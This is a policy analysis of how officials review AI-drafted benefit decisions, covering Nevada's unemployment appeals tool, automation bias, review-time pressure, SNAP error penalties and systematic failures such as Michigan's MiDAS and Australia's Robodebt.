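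But people can miss a model's mistakes even when they have the evidence to catch them, as the Greek teachers did with the correct answers listed in front of them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted patients by how sensitive they were to a made-up treatment. Doctors trusted the sorting even though the results showed it was wrong. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the treatment didn't work for anyone. The Colorado teams may have resisted their scores because they had already formed a view from the evidence, which is one argument for having officials decide before they see the model's output.

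A bare score is also easier to dismiss than fluent text. A score of 16 out of 20 comes without reasons, so a team that disagrees needs only one of its own, whereas a paragraph explaining why a client can't deduct bus fares already includes an argument. I expect this to matter a lot for drafted decisions, but the evidence is mixed, because the Greek teachers and the doctors in the sorting experiments deferred to a bare number or label. None of these experiments gave some people wrong advice as prose and others the same advice as a score, so we can't tell from them how much fluency adds to deference.

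The experiments all used far more errors than an agency would tolerate. Errors appeared in up to 47% of suggestions in Los Angeles, half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, and four of the 18 replies to patients. If a model were wrong in one case in a hundred, an official who decides 200 cases a month would see two errors and 198 correct drafts, and so would have good reason to expect the next draft to be correct. Zerilli and colleagues report that decades of automation research show people become less watchful as systems improve, and that experts are as vulnerable as novices. The Los Angeles caseworkers didn't adjust how often they agreed with the chatbot to match its quality, but they used it for less than about an hour, which is too short to show how habits form over months.

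When errors are rare, an agency can also easily misread its own trial. If a drafting tool were right 95% of the time, officials who used it would probably make better decisions on average than before, and a trial comparing average accuracy would rightly count it as a success. But in an office that handles 100,000 cases, the tool would still produce 5,000 wrong drafts, and at the catch rate measured in Los Angeles, officials would issue more than 4,000 of them as decisions.

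## What do time pressure and targets do to review?

Officials usually review drafts while other claims wait, and the federal government judges their agencies partly on speed. The US Department of Labor expects states to decide at least 60% of first-level unemployment appeals within 30 days and 80% within 45. It also has states grade a sample of hearings and rulings for quality, though careless rulings are much harder to count than late ones.

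Nevada bought its tool for drafting appeal rulings mainly to save time. The state has given enough figures to work out how much time is left for careful review.

### Nevada's appeals tool

People in Nevada who disagree with a decision on their unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. During the pandemic, claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 a week, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. By 2023 more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. That September the state's employment department, DETR, began working with Google on a faster way to decide them.

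Hearings take place on Zoom, and software transcribes them. The tool compares the transcript and documents with a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, then drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. A referee who agrees signs it. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, told Gizmodo that a referee who disagrees will revise the document and the department will investigate the discrepancy. This is a sensible way to find the tool's faults, but because only revisions prompt an investigation, a tired referee with a borderline case may prefer to sign.

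The Nevada Board of Examiners (2024), a panel that includes the governor, considered the contract on August 13, 2024. It was worth $1,025,750 in federal money and went through a reseller, Carahsoft. By March 2026 the total price had reached $2.6 million, and the department had spent about $1.1 million of that.

The contract required a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judged the tool's decision correct, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department tested the tool on old appeals and wants the true rate to be a bit higher. At exactly 90%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, as judged by employees of the state that is buying the tool.

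The 90% figure is also hard to judge because referees make mistakes too, and two of them might disagree about whether a claimant is telling the truth. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernization in Colorado and at the Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use these tools only after establishing that they are at least as good as a person. To do that, Nevada would need its referees' unaided rulings graded in the same way as the tool's, and it has published no such comparison.

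During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and didn't gather information from all the appeal documents. Sewell says the department has fixed both problems. If they return, a referee can catch a wrong citation by looking up the law, but to notice that the tool missed a document, the referee would have to remember it from the hearing.

An error that a referee misses can be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgment for a referee's on questions of fact. If the tool invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the court may be unable to correct the error.

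### The launch, and what the backlog shows

In 2024 Nevada expected to launch the tool within months. In March 2026 it was still preparing to start "in the coming weeks", and Sewell said teaching the AI to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected. The department also abandoned a separate AI project for invoices because it didn't deliver the promised benefits. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, treats that failure as a warning in *Wrong answers, faster* (2026), an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. But by delaying one tool over its accuracy and dropping another, the department has shown some of the caution its critics want.

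Accounts of when referees began using the tool conflict. In May 2025, Route Fifty described it as already in use and reported the state's estimate that it had made approvals four times faster. Carl Stanfield, the department's technology chief, said the backlog was "pretty much caught up now". Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, an entry for a 2025 award, claimed that the department had cut the time to reach a decision by up to 75%. But the department was still testing the tool on old appeals ten months later, so those claims may describe tests rather than live cases.

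The tool also can't have cleared most of the backlog, because Nevada had worked through almost nine-tenths of the original 40,000 before the tool was finished. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that more than 10,000 appeals were outstanding in mid-2024, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic. A month after the state approved the contract, Sewell put the number of outstanding appeals below 5,000. The award entry also cites the Department of Justice as outside proof that decisions are timely, but the Department of Labor sets the timeliness standards for these appeals.

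Driscoll writes that the department has now rolled out the tool. Nevada doesn't appear to have published any results since, such as the number of rulings drafted, how many the referees changed, or how many a higher body later reversed. The department says two state workers take part in each case, one of whom is the referee who signs the ruling. The other could be a real protection if they examine the evidence separately, but would add little if they only check that the ruling is complete. It isn't clear from the public accounts which of these the second worker does.

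### How much time does the tool save?

In 2024, Stanfield said that a referee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, and that the tool could produce a ruling within five minutes. The five minutes did not include the referee's review, which a department spokesperson has since said takes between 10 and 30 minutes. The same work without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours.

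| Time without the tool | Change with a 10-minute review | Change with a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |
| 35 minutes | 20 minutes saved | No change |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes saved | 25 minutes saved |
| 3 hours | 165 minutes saved | 145 minutes saved |

These figures include the five minutes the tool takes, which a referee could spend on something else. Even without those minutes, the tool saves no time on a ten-minute case. To save time on simple appeals, the department has to either leave the tool out of them or have referees review the drafts in less than ten minutes.

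Stanfield gave a much shorter review time in 2025, when he told Route Fifty that the tool took two minutes and the referee another three to five. Going from three hours to seven minutes would make the process about 25 times faster. The state's estimate of four times faster implies about 45 minutes a case, which is closer to the longer reviews the department now describes. The department raised its estimate of review time after more testing, which is mildly encouraging because agencies under pressure usually have reason to lower it.

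Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services argues that the state will get the savings it wants only if the review is "very cursory". The department's figures show she is right about short cases. In a three-hour case, though, a referee could spend an hour and a half checking the draft and still finish in about half the time. Long cases therefore leave room for careful review, as long as the agency accepts a smaller saving than cursory review would bring.

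Whether 30 minutes is enough depends on what the referee has to check. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. If people speak at 150 words a minute, the transcript would be about 45,000 words long and take three hours to read at 250 words a minute. In half an hour, a referee could read a sixth of it, and only if they didn't open any exhibits or look up any law. For the longest cases, the review has to rely heavily on what the referee remembers.

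### Does it help that the referee heard the case?

Stanfield's answer is that the referees "were there" and know what to look for, which is the best argument for Nevada's design. A referee who heard the father in the earlier example say he had asked to stay on days might notice immediately that the summary left this out, while an official who had only the file would have to find page 31. The medical experiments suggested that reviewers catch more errors when they know the case themselves.

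A draft that arrives the same afternoon as the hearing could even help, because the referee can check it while the testimony is fresh instead of writing the ruling weeks and dozens of hearings later. But much of this advantage disappears if drafts pile up and the referee reviews them in batches.

Supporters can also argue that drafting is separate from judging, so having software do it takes nothing away from the referee's judgement. A referee may know by the end of the hearing that the father should win, and then spend most of the three hours setting out the facts and finding the right section of the law. In the award entry, the department says the tool frees referees to concentrate on legal interpretation and the credibility of witnesses.

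I think this argument is only partly right for Nevada, because the tool recommends the outcome as well as writing the reasons. A referee who has already reached a view can compare it with the draft, but an undecided one may anchor on the tool's recommendation and no longer has to test a conclusion by writing out the reasons for it. Stanfield also called the software "somewhat of a training tool", since it can find law that a referee has never seen. That helps new referees, but they are also less able to tell when the tool has picked the wrong law.

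Time pressure can weaken even a good referee's review, because the hearing takes as long as it did before. Suppose hearings last an hour on average and a referee works 40 hours a week. At three hours per ruling, the referee can decide ten cases a week. With the tool, the time for each review depends on how many cases the department expects:

| Cases expected each week | Time left to review each draft |
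|---|---|
| 20 | 60 minutes |
| 26 | 32 minutes |
| 30 | 20 minutes |
| 35 | 9 minutes |

Raising the target from 26 cases to 35, or by about a third, cuts the review by almost three-quarters. This can happen without anyone telling referees to skim, because a manager who sees them finish 26 cases comfortably may ask for a few more, and the review is the easiest part to shorten.

The tool's $2.6 million price adds to the pressure to review quickly. If a referee's time costs $50 an hour, saving two and a half hours on a case is worth $125, so Nevada would need to decide about 20,800 such cases to recover the price. If each review took 90 minutes, the tool would save less time per case and the state would need about 34,700. Both figures are more than four times Nevada's backlog, which had already fallen below 5,000.

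Driscoll argues that referees who consistently reject the tool's drafts know they have become "the bottleneck". State senator Skip Daly worries about habit, saying, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Neither has evidence yet from Nevada's referees, and the department could prove them wrong by publishing how long the reviews take and what they change. But at other organisations, decisions that a human was required to make have sometimes involved very little review.

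### When staff almost never disagree

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Software calculated each person's category from registration details and interview answers, using a scoring formula rather than a language model. Employment office counsellors could change the result, and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system.

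Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska examined this oversight in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022). The reasons staff so rarely intervened fall under four headings:

- **Policy.** The government introduced the categories to make decisions more uniform and direct limited help to particular groups, so a counsellor who changed them often was working against the purpose of the system.
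- **Organisation.** Counsellors had many clients and little time, and Panoptykon reported that some feared trouble with their supervisors.
- **Professional attitudes.** Some regarded the computer's result as more objective than their own judgement.
- **Technology.** Counsellors couldn't easily see how the answers produced the score, which made it hard to explain why a result was wrong.

Only the third of these closely resembles automation bias. Training officials to be sceptical of software wouldn't have given the counsellors more time or made their supervisors more tolerant. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

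The 0.58% figure doesn't prove that the counsellors were rubber-stamping. The software may usually have been right, although it's hard to define a right answer when the question is which category a person belongs in. A counsellor who disagreed might also have got a different category by recording an interview answer differently, which wouldn't count as a change to the result.

The same problem affects any agency that reports a low override rate. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 drafts and change 20 of them:

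| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 100 |
| Drafts changed | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions issued | 0 | 80 |

An office with a good model and excellent reviewers could have the same override rate as an office whose model just meets Nevada's 90% requirement and whose reviewers miss four errors out of five. A manager who looked only at that rate couldn't tell the two offices apart, and might praise both.

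The override rate becomes useful when an agency also has an independent estimate of the model's error rate. Reviewers can't correct more wrong drafts than they change, so the share of errors they catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If 10% of Nevada's drafts are wrong and referees change 4% of all drafts, they catch at most 40% of the errors, and fewer if some of the drafts they change were correct. In Poland, if the software had been wrong in just 5% of cases, the counsellors could have corrected at most about 12% of its errors.

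Time records can sometimes show whether reviewers examined the cases when override rates can't. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a private American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas five minutes a case would have taken 25,000. The company's software, which didn't use a language model, flagged treatments that weren't on its list of accepted treatments for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches.

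Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so these signatures weren't individual reviews. That doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong, since a refusal based on a simple mismatch can be correct. Cigna disputed the reporting, and said the process sped up payment for routine claims and applied only after patients had received treatment. Driscoll cites the 1.2 seconds in his case against Nevada's tool and says the state is importing the same type of model. That comparison goes too far, because the referees hold a hearing in every case and the department expects them to spend at least 10 minutes on the draft. But the Cigna case shows that professionals can keep signing decisions, as a rule requires, without reviewing each one.

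### How SNAP's error penalty could favour refusals

SNAP officials face a different kind of target. From October 2027, the 2025 federal law ties each state's share of food benefit costs to its payment error rate.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The law gives some states with very high error rates extra time before they have to pay. The national rate, 10.62%, is in the highest band.

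Because the share rises in steps, a tiny increase in the error rate can cost a state a lot of money. Michigan's error rate of 9.89% in fiscal 2025 would put it in the band where a state pays 10% of benefit costs. A state with that rate that issues $3 billion in benefits a year would owe $300 million. If its error rate rose by 0.11 percentage points, or about $3.3 million in extra errors, it would owe $450 million. A state that close to the next band has good reason to press its staff to prevent every payment error they can.

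A wrongful refusal doesn't count towards the payment error rate. It goes into a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, which has no effect on what the state pays. Consider an official who is unsure about a family that should get $400 a month:

| Official's decision | If the family is entitled to $400 | If the family is entitled to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $400 | No error | $400 counts as an overpayment |
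| Pay $300 | $100 counts as an underpayment | $300 counts as an overpayment |
| Refuse | No payment error | No error |

Refusing is the only choice that can never raise the state's payment error rate. The rate counts underpayments too, so it discourages officials from trimming a benefit to be safe, but it is still biased towards refusing families or ending their benefits. If 100 families were in this position and 80 of them were eligible, paying them all would add $8,000 a month in errors. Refusing them all would add no errors but would deny the eligible families $32,000 a month.

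Software that flags possible errors, such as Michigan's MiCARA, could strengthen this bias. If a specialist approves a flagged case and the payment turns out to be wrong, the record shows that they had a warning. If they instead ask for another document and it never arrives, the case closes and no payment error can follow. The specialist may be acting in good faith, since asking for proof is part of the job.

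Officials also have reasons to resist this pressure. They have a legal duty to pay eligible families, refused families can appeal, and checking a flagged case can reveal a forgotten deduction that raises the benefit. The separate measure of wrongful refusals also gives federal reviewers a way to notice some problems. But states faced no comparable financial penalty for the faulty denials that Martin and colleagues found to be so common.

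Evidence from before AI suggests that pressure to reduce payment errors can lead people to lose their benefits. In the 1990s many states made working families prove their eligibility at least every three months. Nader Kabbani and Parke Wilde found in *Short Recertification Periods in the U.S. Food Stamp Program* (2003) that this reduced both payment errors and participation. The study shows that a state can improve its error rate by making benefits harder to keep, but it doesn't measure wrongful refusals, because some of the people who left may no longer have been eligible.

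Targets have also distorted the reviews that measure errors. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had followed a consultant's advice to bias their SNAP quality reviews, lowering their reported error rates and helping them earn bonuses. Those reviewers were checking officials' work rather than a model's, and the bonuses were far smaller than the costs states now face.

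There is no direct evidence yet that AI flags are pushing SNAP officials towards refusals. A fall in SNAP enrollment wouldn't show that they are, because the same 2025 law also extended the program's work requirements. A better test would be to hide the flags on a random sample of cases, compare refusal rates with and without them, and have someone else check whether any extra refusals were correct.

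## How far can one error spread once sign-off is a formality?

If officials sign whatever the model drafts, the harm depends on the kind of error. Scattered errors are unrelated mistakes, such as a misread date in one file and an overlooked letter in another, and officials working alone make plenty of them too. A systematic error keeps harming people until somebody stops it. Critics' claim that rubber-stamping removes any limit on the harm therefore applies mainly to systematic errors.

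### Scattered errors

The number of scattered errors that get past the officials is

N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of cases, e is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and c is the catch rate. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases, the model is wrong in 5% of them, and officials catch a fifth of its errors. The office then issues 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 400 wrong decisions that began with the model.

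The formula leaves out the mistakes officials add by changing correct drafts. If they wrongly change 2% of the 9,500 correct drafts, they add 190 wrong decisions, for a total of 590. The table compares this with other invented cases.

| How the office decides 10,000 cases | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Officials alone, wrong in 10% of cases | 1,000 |
| Model wrong in 5%, officials sign everything | 500 |
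| Model wrong in 5%, officials catch a fifth of errors and spoil 2% of correct drafts | 590 |
| Model wrong in 15%, same review | 1,370 |

With the better model, the office gets better results than unaided officials even if nobody reads the drafts. Review makes the results slightly worse, because officials fix 100 drafts and spoil 190. With the weaker model, the same review leaves the public worse off than before.

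It's hard to say which row describes a real agency, because SNAP's payment error rate measures dollars rather than cases, and the figure for faulty denials includes denials whose only known fault was the notice. To find the model's own error rate, an agency has to check a random sample of its outputs, as Martin and colleagues recommend. It also has to look at who bears the errors, since 500 wrongful refusals harm families more than 1,000 small overpayments do.

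### Systematic errors

For a systematic error, the number of wrong decisions is

affected cases per day × days until detection × (1 − c)

Suppose a model misreads the rule on medical deductions, the misreading affects 50 cases a day, and officials catch 5% of the wrong drafts. Over a year they issue 50 × 365 × 0.95, or about 17,300 wrong decisions. They also correct about 900 drafts, but each official fixes only the case at hand, so the model keeps misreading the rule.

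If the agency pools the corrections and halts these cases after the fifth correction, the halt comes on the second day, after about 95 wrong decisions. Officials catch one wrong draft in 20, so five corrections take about 100 affected cases on average. With so few corrections, the total varies by chance, but nine times out of ten the halt would come after about 40 to 180 cases.

| Catch rate | Wrong decisions in a year, no pooling | Wrong decisions before a halt at five corrections |
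|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18,250 | No halt, so 18,250 in a year |
| 1% | About 18,100 | 495 |
| 5% | About 17,300 | 95 |
| 20% | 14,600 | 20 |
| 50% | 9,125 | 5 |

These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that an agency gains far more from pooling and comparing corrections than from asking officials to try harder. Raising the catch rate from 5% to 50% without pooling roughly halves the harm, while pooling with the catch rate still at 5% removes more than 99% of it.

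Case-by-case sign-off reduces the harm but doesn't cap it, because wrong decisions keep accumulating for as long as the fault lasts. With pooling, the average number of wrong decisions before a halt is 5 × (1 − c) ÷ c, regardless of how many cases the office handles. But the agency has to stop promptly, because officials will issue another 665 wrong decisions if drafts keep going out during a two-week investigation.

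The calculation assumes that the five corrections stand out from officials' other changes. If officials review 1,000 drafts a day and change 5% of them for unrelated reasons, they make 50 changes a day, and the fault adds only two or three. A rule that halts work after any five changes would therefore trigger every morning. Someone has to record which rule each correction concerns, so that five corrections to the medical deduction can be told apart from five corrected addresses.

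It also assumes that reviewers don't all miss the same error. The catch rate in the Los Angeles experiment was an average over many questions, so caseworkers may have caught some errors often and others almost never. If no official knows the rule the model has misread, there are no corrections to pool. A volume limit would still work, since an agency that can issue only 500 decisions of one kind before an independent check will have issued at most 500 wrong ones by then.

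### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had a systematic error on about this scale without using a language model. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked for unemployment fraud by comparing what claimants reported with what their employers reported. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, and was applied to cases going back to 2007. A fraud finding carried a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

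One fault was averaging quarterly earnings across every week of the quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in ten weeks, loses his job, and claims benefits for the last three weeks of the quarter. His employer reports only the quarterly total. Spread over 13 weeks, it comes to $500 a week, so he appears to have worked during the weeks he claimed.

Early in its review, Michigan re-examined 22,427 fraud findings and decided that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (February 2017) put the number of people affected at about 40,000.

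The completed review gave a higher number of people and a lower error rate. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counted 49,910 people with fraud allegations from the period. Software alone had decided 40,195 of the cases that nobody appealed, and the state reversed 85% of those findings. That is about 34,000 wrong findings in 22 months, or 50 a day. The agency said most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud.

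Another 22,589 cases started with the software and then went to an investigator. The state reversed 44% of these, about half the rate for the software alone. Investigators may have made the findings more accurate, but the two groups of cases may also have differed to begin with. The figures also don't show how often investigators caught the software's errors, because they cover only people who received a fraud penalty, not those the investigators cleared.

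The same fault passed through thousands of times even when staff were involved. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement and attributed 72% of them, nearly 5,000 cases, to quarterly averaging. The staff may not have been careless, since averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. Officials have little reason to override software that follows their employer's policy, so when the policy is wrong, they can miss nearly all of the resulting errors however carefully they read.

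The problem was much easier to see in the totals than in any single case. While the system was still running, Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency had established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

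Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud determination and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. A court did not approve compensation until January 2024, in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt made a similar mistake with annual income. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the welfare department averaged yearly totals from the tax office. If a student earned $13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the department counted $500 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly reported none. It could then claim that it had overpaid her.

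Before Robodebt, computer matching found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, get details from the employer. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by Australia's acting ombudsman, reports that the department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. The old process had limited the harm partly because it was slow. Even if officers got every case wrong, they could pursue only about 20,000 people a year. By automating most of their work, the department removed both that limit and the officers' check.

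Putting people back into the process wouldn't have been enough, though. From July 2015, before the online system started, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, staff guidance from the successor agency, Services Australia, lists a manual process among the program's versions. A royal commission, or public inquiry, found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the later online version, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

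People noticed the fault long before the government stopped it. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), gives the sequence:

- In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week.
- By December 2016, the press was full of demonstrably wrong debts.
- In April 2017, the ombudsman's report said the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. Ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.
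- In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

Public evidence appeared about three months after the full launch, and the halt came almost three years after that. The days in the formula for systematic errors therefore run until someone with authority stops the process, which may be long after the first person notices the fault. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

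### What changes with a language model?

MiDAS and Robodebt used fixed calculations that a critic could write down and test. A language model's mistakes can depend on wording, which may make a fault smaller but harder to find. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that small changes in a prompt can make a model's output inconsistent in format. Suppose a model misunderstands "they cut my hours" but correctly reads "my employer reduced my hours", and so gets 10 cases a day wrong instead of 50. If officials catch 5% of the errors, they would take ten days instead of two to make five corrections. They might also record those corrections under different headings, since no single rule is obviously at fault. But an official might see two similar families get different results, a clue that was missing in Robodebt because it applied the same arithmetic to everyone.

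The vendor can also change the model after the agency has tested it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a way to keep using a fixed version, and none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one the company had evaluated. Companies can also alter a system's instructions or safety filters without changing the model. According to Google's documentation for Vertex AI, the platform Michigan's MiCARA runs on, one kind of Gemini model name always points to the latest stable version. This matters for MiCARA only if it uses a Gemini model, and Michigan hasn't disclosed whether it does.

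An agency may not notice a bad update for days or weeks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023 that set off no monitoring alert and came to light through developers' forum posts after about a week. It puts the usual delay for this kind of failure at between a day and several weeks. In the example with 50 affected cases a day, a week's delay means about 330 wrong decisions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code from one model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. It suggests that the vendor's systems had changed, but this was a small manual trial, and a model can also give different answers to the same request by chance.

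Staying on one version of the model protects an agency from some of these surprises, but it also keeps the model's existing faults, and the agency still has to test a replacement when the vendor retires that version.

### When many agencies use the same model

Agencies that share a model might all make the same mistake on the same day. If ten states each have 50 affected cases a day, the fault reaches 500 families daily. If each state waited for five corrections of its own before stopping, the states would together issue about 950 wrong decisions. If they pooled their corrections, the fifth would arrive on the first day, after about 100 cases and 95 wrong decisions across all ten states. Sharing a model therefore spreads a fault faster, but states that pool their corrections can also find it sooner. Not every fault would spread this way, because states differ in their rules and in the instructions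 they give the model.

Buying from different vendors limits the spread of errors less than it seems, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three vendors' models on 568 forecasting questions.

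Some of this overlap may only reflect how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models can appear to depend on one another just because they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. That is a good reason not to call the overlap a defect of the models. But whatever the cause, a second model doesn't protect a claimant if it gets the same obscure deduction wrong.

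Because models can share errors, an agency that checks a drafting model with another model could easily underestimate the drafting model's error rate. Kim and colleagues had some models mark others' answers and found that each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The agency needs at least some cases whose correct answers people have established independently.

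The same study simulated job applications using real résumés. When 20 employers each chose a model at random to rank applicants for the same job description, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. With random rankings, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the gap isn't all error. But a family that applies for food aid, Medicaid and unemployment pay could face a similar risk, since a model that misreads the family's income for one program may misread it for all three.

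### Do appeals catch what sign-off misses?

Appeals bring in a decision-maker who hears from the person affected, but few people appeal. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period and another 62,784 went unchallenged, so about 7% of these cases were appealed. Claimants had 30 days to appeal before the finding became final and the state could take money from their wages and tax refunds.

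Even if few people appeal, their cases can reveal a large fault if someone compares the rulings. In the example with 50 affected cases a day and a 5% catch rate, officials issue 47 or 48 wrong decisions daily. If 7% of those people appeal, about three new appeals arrive each day. If each ruling takes 60 days and every appeal succeeds, the fifth reversal comes after about two months, when some 2,900 people have received wrong decisions. That is far fewer than the 17,300 who would receive them in a year, but about 30 times as many as if someone had pooled the officials' own corrections.

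Successful appeals are also too common to alert managers to a problem by themselves. Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, often after hearing facts the agency didn't have. A manager who sees another reversal may reasonably assume it was due to new evidence. To spot a repeated fault, someone has to sort the rulings by reason, as with officials' corrections.

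Appeals identified the fault in Robodebt, but the department carried on. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaged income couldn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed the tribunal's directions for each person who had appealed, but it "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to the commission's report, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily learn that the argument had worked. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling on averaging.

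The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended creating a system to bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and publishing rulings with wider implications. Both measures would use one person's successful appeal to warn that other cases may have the same error. They would still depend on people being able to appeal. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, so recipients had little idea what to dispute.

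Appeals also reveal only the errors that give families too little. If a fault in the model causes 50 families a day to be overpaid, none of them has a reason to complain, and they may first learn of the mistake when the state asks for the money back.

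## What does the law require of the person who signs?

A family that appeals a refusal can argue that the official got the facts or the rules wrong. The applicable law determines whether it can also argue that no official really decided the case. Some laws specify who must sign but not how carefully that person must review the case. Others require a genuine review, though the family usually has to find out and prove that there wasn't one.

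| Rules | What a person has to do | Would signing unread drafts comply? |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP staffing rules | A state civil servant certifies the household | Apparently, because the rules set no standard of review |
| EU data protection law | Have a real influence on the result, unless a law authorises automation | No |
| British data protection law | Be meaningfully involved, or the agency must offer extra safeguards | Only with the safeguards |
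| EU AI Act | Understand the system and be able to override it | Probably not, once the duties apply |
| US federal rules for high-impact AI | Provide oversight suited to the use | Probably not, but the rules don't bind states |
| US Constitution | Hold a fair hearing before welfare payments stop | Not at the hearing; the first decision has no such test |

### SNAP specifies who signs

Federal law requires states to use merit staff, civil servants hired for ability rather than political loyalty, to certify SNAP households. Certification includes interviewing the household, determining its eligibility and benefit, and making any change that could affect either, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024). Contractors may scan documents and, with federal approval, help a household get missing ones. They may not enter data into any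 field that could affect the household's benefit. For example, a contractor may not type the pay period from a pay stub into the eligibility system, even though the task looks clerical.

The federal agency set these limits after states tried using private contractors in certification. It reports that those states passed cases among too many people, many of whom knew too little about the program. The failures cost the federal government a lot of money and harmed many applicants.

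USDA places fewer restrictions on bots than on contractors. Its February 2025 memo lets Georgia's bot prepare a renewal for a civil servant to review and certify, but sets no minimum for that review. An official who approved each renewal after a few seconds would apparently satisfy the staffing rule, so a family that lost its benefits would have to show that the result was wrong.

The same memo accepts a bot in Texas that can start the process of ending someone's benefits without a signature. The bot compares death records with the state's eligibility system. When it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case to send a notice of adverse action, which goes to a living person if the death record is wrong.

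AI gets closer scrutiny, and states need federal approval to use it. The same requirement covers any software that flags cases for more review than usual, so it would apply to tools like Michigan's MiCARA. States must explain how the tool would change the duties of merit staff, how they will limit bias, and how they will monitor accuracy once the tool is in use. These requirements probably protect families more than an official's signature does, because the signature doesn't show how often the tool is wrong. But the memo is guidance and doesn't have the force of law. It is also somewhat looser than the January 2024 version, which, as APHSA describes it, required a waiver or a demonstration project for any use of AI. The current memo requires those only for tools that would depart from the regulations or the statute.

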